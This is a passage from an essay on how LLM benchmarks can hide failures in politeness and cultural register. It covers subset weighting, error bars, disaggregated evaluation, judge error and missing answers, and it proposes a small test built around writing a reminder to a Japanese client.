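A benchmark can also cover a subject without testing the relevant skill. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks, one of them about culture and language. It labeled 61 percent as needing only recall of a fact or rule. When Kim and colleagues wrote harder questions that relied on the same knowledge, misapplying that knowledge accounted for 77 percent of three Korean models' errors, up from 37 percent. This suggests that recall and application are separate skills. *KLEAR* does not test honorifics, but a model could likewise correctly answer that formal reports take *hapsyo* and still write one in *haeyo*.

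If a benchmark does include politeness items, their effect depends on their weight. The headline score is a weighted sum:

headline score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …

Each s is the accuracy on one subset and each w is that subset's share of the items. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items turn on politeness, and a model gets 90 percent of every subset right. After an update, it gets only 8 of those 20 right:

Before: 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 90 = 90.0

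After: 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 40 = 89.0

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator had drawn different questions of the same kind:

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 points

The collapse in politeness therefore lowers the headline score by about one standard error, which most developers would ignore. If accuracy on the other 980 items rose by one point at the same time, the headline score would not change.

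Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which is more sensitive because both answered the same items. If the ten lost answers were the only change, the standard error of the difference would be 0.31 points, and the drop would be clearly significant. But an update usually changes many answers. If 40 others improved and 40 got worse, the standard error would be back at 0.95. Even if the drop were significant, the developer could not conclude from it that politeness was the cause.

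Reporting the subset separately solves only part of the problem, because 20 items are too few. To measure an accuracy of about 40 percent to within five points, with 95 percent confidence, an evaluator needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² ≈ 370 items

With 20 items, the margin is about 21 points either way. The usual formula is also unreliable in small samples. For the original 18 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval of 77 to 103 percent. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the formula usually makes error bars far too small on small benchmarks, and they advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 70 to 97 percent for the same score.

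Near-copies add less information than new items. In a set of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages (2,500 items in total), Miller found that the true standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. If politeness items resembled each other as closely, the evaluator would need about 1,300 of them (370 × 1.88²) instead of 370. This matters for tests such as TaarofBench, whose scenarios come in groups of variants.

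Estimating a headline score takes far fewer questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' scores on the whole of MMLU from 100 selected questions, with an average error below two percent. A random 100 items from the invented benchmark would include about two on politeness. A team that shortens its tests to save money can therefore lose nearly all its evidence on politeness while its headline score stays accurate.

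### Splitting results along the wrong line

Reporting results separately for different groups is called disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is about groups of people, but the method works equally well for groups of situations, such as requests to a superior.

The evaluator has to know which groups to separate. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines failures in groups that nobody had labelled, which it calls hidden stratification. One model, built to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who read through its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.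 The score was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model did worse on untreated patients, who were in the most danger, but 80 percent of the cases in the test set already had a drain.

Similarly, BanglaSocialBench's averages by setting could not reveal errors that depend on age. Splitting by age as well may still not be enough. Take an invented model that looks only at the setting, and uses the familiar pronoun at home and the respectful one at work:

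| | At home | At work | Both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder to younger | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Younger to elder | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| Both age relations | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Only the four inner cells, which combine age and setting, show that the model is too familiar with a grandmother and too formal with a junior colleague. The averages by age and by setting show no gap. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting such combinations for this reason, though each cell then needs enough items.

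Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden groups. Experts can label the likely groups in advance, but they will miss any they have not thought of. Someone can look for a pattern in the errors, which is how the radiologist found the drains. Or a program can sort cases into clusters and flag those with many errors. On the lung X-rays, 17 percent of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84 percent in the low-error one, so a reader would probably have spotted the difference. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters revealed little. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures do not always match the information developers have. For politeness, that information is usually the language and the topic, but the failure may depend on which person is older.

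### What the judge and the prompt remove

Even the right subset gives the wrong score if the judge cannot recognize the failure. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* tested its LLM judge on 135 remarks that people had labelled with Brown and Levinson's strategies. The judge agreed with 70 percent of the labels, recognizing all 31 bald remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record ones. The annotators knew the speaker's private opinion, but the judge did not. When someone who had given a recital zero out of three said "It was interesting", the annotators could tell that this was veiled criticism. The remark is ambiguous without the speaker's opinion, so a better judge would not fix this unless it also received that opinion.

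A judge's errors shrink real changes in a predictable way:

reported score = share right × pass rate for right answers + share wrong × pass rate for wrong answers

If the judge in the earlier example passes 95 percent of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the fall from 90 to 40 percent appears as one from 90.5 to 68 percent. The headline score drops by 0.45 points, which is less than half a standard error.

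Prompts can remove a failure before anybody grades it. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar mistake in testing face recognition. A system can identify a face only after another system has detected it, so a test that uses only images with detected faces misses every failure of detection. A prompt that asks for *hapsyo* likewise skips the step in which a model has to notice that the situation is formal. If lucky guesses are rare, then:

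right in ordinary use ≈ share of situations recognized × share right once recognized

A model that recognizes half of the formal situations, and writes correctly in 90 percent of those, will be right in about 45 percent of formal situations. If the prompt includes an instruction to write formally, the same model scores 90 percent. Miao and colleagues' results suggest adding a step between recognizing the situation and writing correctly, since the models they tested often identified the user's country and still failed to use its units. An evaluator can measure the drop in score by running the same items with and without the instruction.

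### Answers that never enter the average

Some failures drop out of scores because the model gives no answer that can be scored. In an invented test of 100 requests, a model answers 80 and handles 60 of those 80 well. Its score is 75 percent if the evaluator drops the 20 missing answers and 60 percent if they count as failures. If the model had answered everything, its score could have been anywhere from 60 to 80 percent.

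Neither rule is always fair. A timeout is not evidence about a model's politeness. But a model that leaves a difficult idiom in English, as some did in *Be My Cheese?*, has avoided the task. A clarifying question may even be the best reply. If a benchmark publishes how many answers were right, wrong and missing, and why each missing one is missing, readers can apply their own rule. It should report these counts for each subset, because 20 missing answers matter far more if they all fall in one subset, such as requests to a superior.

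### The case for a single score

Developers can reasonably defend publishing one number, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put the figure at 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. If general ability explains this much of the variation, a good average should rank models well, and progress should raise scores on every subset.

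But Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The results show that a coding score helps to predict a mathematics score, but they don't test whether it predicts how a model addresses a grandmother. The factor also seems to be weakening. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64 percent among those released since September 2024, although the later group has only four models. Earlier work found that scores were less closely related. One study reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reported an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, so one score explains about 31 percent of the variation in another.

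Choi and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence because they compared general ability with cultural sensitivity directly. They gave ten leading models 500 questions from Global MMLU in each language. Across 100 combinations of model and language, accuracy on these questions correlated strongly with recognition of cultural problems (r = 0.84). That supports the defence. Yet the averages for two of the languages look like this:

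| | English | Hindi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 89.2% | 84.9% | 4.3 points |
| Cultural problems recognized | 69.5% | 37.7% | 31.8 points |

Each country has its own set of problems, so the Indian set may simply be harder than the American one. Even so, nobody could have predicted a recognition rate of 38 percent from a general score of 85. A company can use a single score to choose the stronger of two models, but not to judge whether that model is good enough for users in India.

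### Results on the newest models

Single scores are least useful when models are close together. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, tested mock politeness in Chinese with scenes from *Empresses in the Palace*, a television drama. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on conceiving within days, and everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited her. The models have to identify what the speaker means, what a particular listener concludes and how each listener reacts, and to label the remark as genuinely polite, mock polite or openly rude. This seems to be the only published politeness result for a GPT-6 model:

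| Model | Overall | Speaker's intent | One listener's conclusion | All listeners' reactions | Politeness label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.5 | 73.2 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 53.3 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.5 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.5 | 62.8 | 64.2 | 49.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | 51.0 | 50.4 | 39.0 | 63.2 |

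DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max have the same overall score but differ by 17 points on politeness labels. The percentages are consistent with a subset of 106 items, of which DeepSeek got 70 right and Qwen 88. That difference is too large to be chance, but it changes the overall score by only 2.3 points, and DeepSeek's lead on intent offsets it. GPT-5 got four fewer items right than GPT-4o on the same subset, which could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5 on all four tasks, as defenders of single scores would expect.

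The test measures how well models understand courtly insults, not how politely they write. Its labels come mainly from one commentator's analysis of the series, though a second source supports about two-thirds of them. Models may also have memorized the plot, since Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy fell from 68 to 58 percent when Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names. Adding a definition of mock politeness to the prompt lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points for all three models they tried, whereas definitions had helped slightly on average in *The Mask of Civility*.

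*PUMA* (2026) tests cultural knowledge with Polish images and documents. Claude Fable 5 averaged 78.0, scoring 90 for reading printed text and 62 for pictures of contemporary life. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 61.7, scoring 88 and 36 on the same two tasks. Reading printed text is a general skill, so high scores on it raise an average that readers may take as a measure of how well a model knows Poland.

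Developers' announcements emphasize other abilities. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Anthropic lists multilingual work among the areas it tested in Claude Opus 5, but a strong multilingual score would be weak evidence about politeness. *MSQA* (2026), which uses 1,064 locally sourced questions in 11 languages, concludes that multilingual performance alone is not a reliable guide even to knowledge of local culture. It does not test whether an answer is tactful.

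### Innodata's benchmark

Innodata, which sells training data and model evaluations, published a broader test in *AI Cultural Alignment Benchmark (ICAB) for LLMs* (Sheffield and Steuck, 2026). Native speakers of seven languages wrote 1,400 prompts, with 150 text and 50 image prompts per language. An LLM judge, with human validation, marked ten models' responses against 15 to 29 criteria per prompt. Some criteria cover dialect and register, and a separate mark covers formality, warmth and deference.

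The design usefully distinguishes national norms from regional ones and labels each criterion as explicit, if the user stated the requirement, or implicit, if the model had to infer it. Models failed implicit criteria more often, except on the technical quality of images. This fits the results of CAPRI and XL-SafetyBench. But the explicit and implicit criteria test different things, so the implicit ones may be harder for other reasons. A fair comparison would test the same norm with and without the user stating it.

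Innodata disclosed how it handled missing answers. It dropped 11 of 7,250 evaluations because of technical errors, too few to have much effect on the overall result, and kept safety refusals in the scores. However, the total doesn't match the published prompt counts. A model would contribute 1,050 evaluations if it answered all the text prompts, 350 if it answered all the image prompts and 1,400 if it answered both, and no combination of these adds up to 7,250. Either some models received only part of a set or the published prompt counts are approximate, which matters for anyone comparing models.

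The failure rates also give every criterion equal weight, so a prompt with 29 criteria counts almost twice as much as one with 15. Innodata offers to sell developers cultural training data, so it benefits if models do badly. An independent team should repeat the grading before anyone relies on the benchmark's rankings, though Innodata's incentive is no reason to dismiss the benchmark.

### A test procedure

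An evaluator who wanted to know whether a model can write to Kenji Tanaka could build a much smaller test. It should specify a norm, for example that suppliers in Japan address a senior client by family name and title and phrase requests humbly, and a population, perhaps people who have worked in Japanese offices for at least five years. *PragAlign* (2026), a system that helps people write replies in Chinese and Japanese, describes each situation by relationship, channel, audience, responsibility, urgency and how firmly the writer commits to the facts. It does not infer the right reply from a cultural label.

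The prompts then ask for the same reminder and change one social fact, without mentioning tone:

| Who will read the reminder | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Tanaka, a senior client | Uses his family name and title, and asks humbly for the figures |
| Tanaka, a close friend from university | Uses a friendly style, since humble forms would sound cold |
| Only the sender, in a private calendar | Addresses nobody and needs no honorifics |

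The friend and calendar entry cases reveal a model that is deferential to everyone. Too much and too little formality may need different limits. With a client, for instance, an evaluator might accept slightly too much formality but hardly any shortfall. *Formal Adequacy Index (based on Polish-language material)* (Patreucha, 2026) compares a text's formality with what the situation calls for and allows a different tolerance in each direction. The index is still preliminary and needs calibration.

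It is hard to write pairs that differ in only one respect. Kim and colleagues gave a language model an explicit list of the knowledge each new question could use, and 1.9 percent of the drafts still required knowledge that wasn't on it. Without the list, the figure was 20.4 percent. A careless rewrite of the Tanaka prompt could similarly change the size of the favour along with the relationship. In a multiple-choice test, the wrong replies should mean the same as the right one and differ only in register, as in Braun's Japanese items.

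Several people from the chosen population should judge each situation independently, and the evaluator should keep their votes, even on the disputed situations that Braun drops when agreement is below 0.6. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) warns that similar average scores can hide different patterns of agreement. For example, two models might each match the majority on 70 percent of items, but if one misses items on which raters were split and the other misses items on which they were unanimous, the second would offend far more people.

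The same people should label a sample of model replies for each situation, including many bad ones, so the evaluator can calculate how often the judge passes good and bad replies in each. A judge that passes half of the overly familiar messages to clients is not usable, even if its average elsewhere is good.

It also helps to choose the subsets before looking at any results. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns. Some group will always look bad by chance, so if reading the errors reveals an unexpected weakness, such as in messages to older women, the evaluator should write new items to test whether it is real.

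The results might then read: "Senior client, 148 of 370 right, 40 percent (35 to 45). Close friend, 333 of 370 right, 90 percent (87 to 93). No missing answers." *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates such intervals and can account for repeated answers to the same item. Failure rates are often clearer than accuracy when scores are high, because even a small drop in accuracy, from 98 to 96 percent, doubles the number of clients who receive an unsuitable message.

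Having native speakers judge 370 items for each of three situations, or 1,110 in total, is expensive. A team with less money could accept a margin of error of ten points instead of five and use about 92 items per situation, which would still be enough to detect a fall from 90 to 40 percent.
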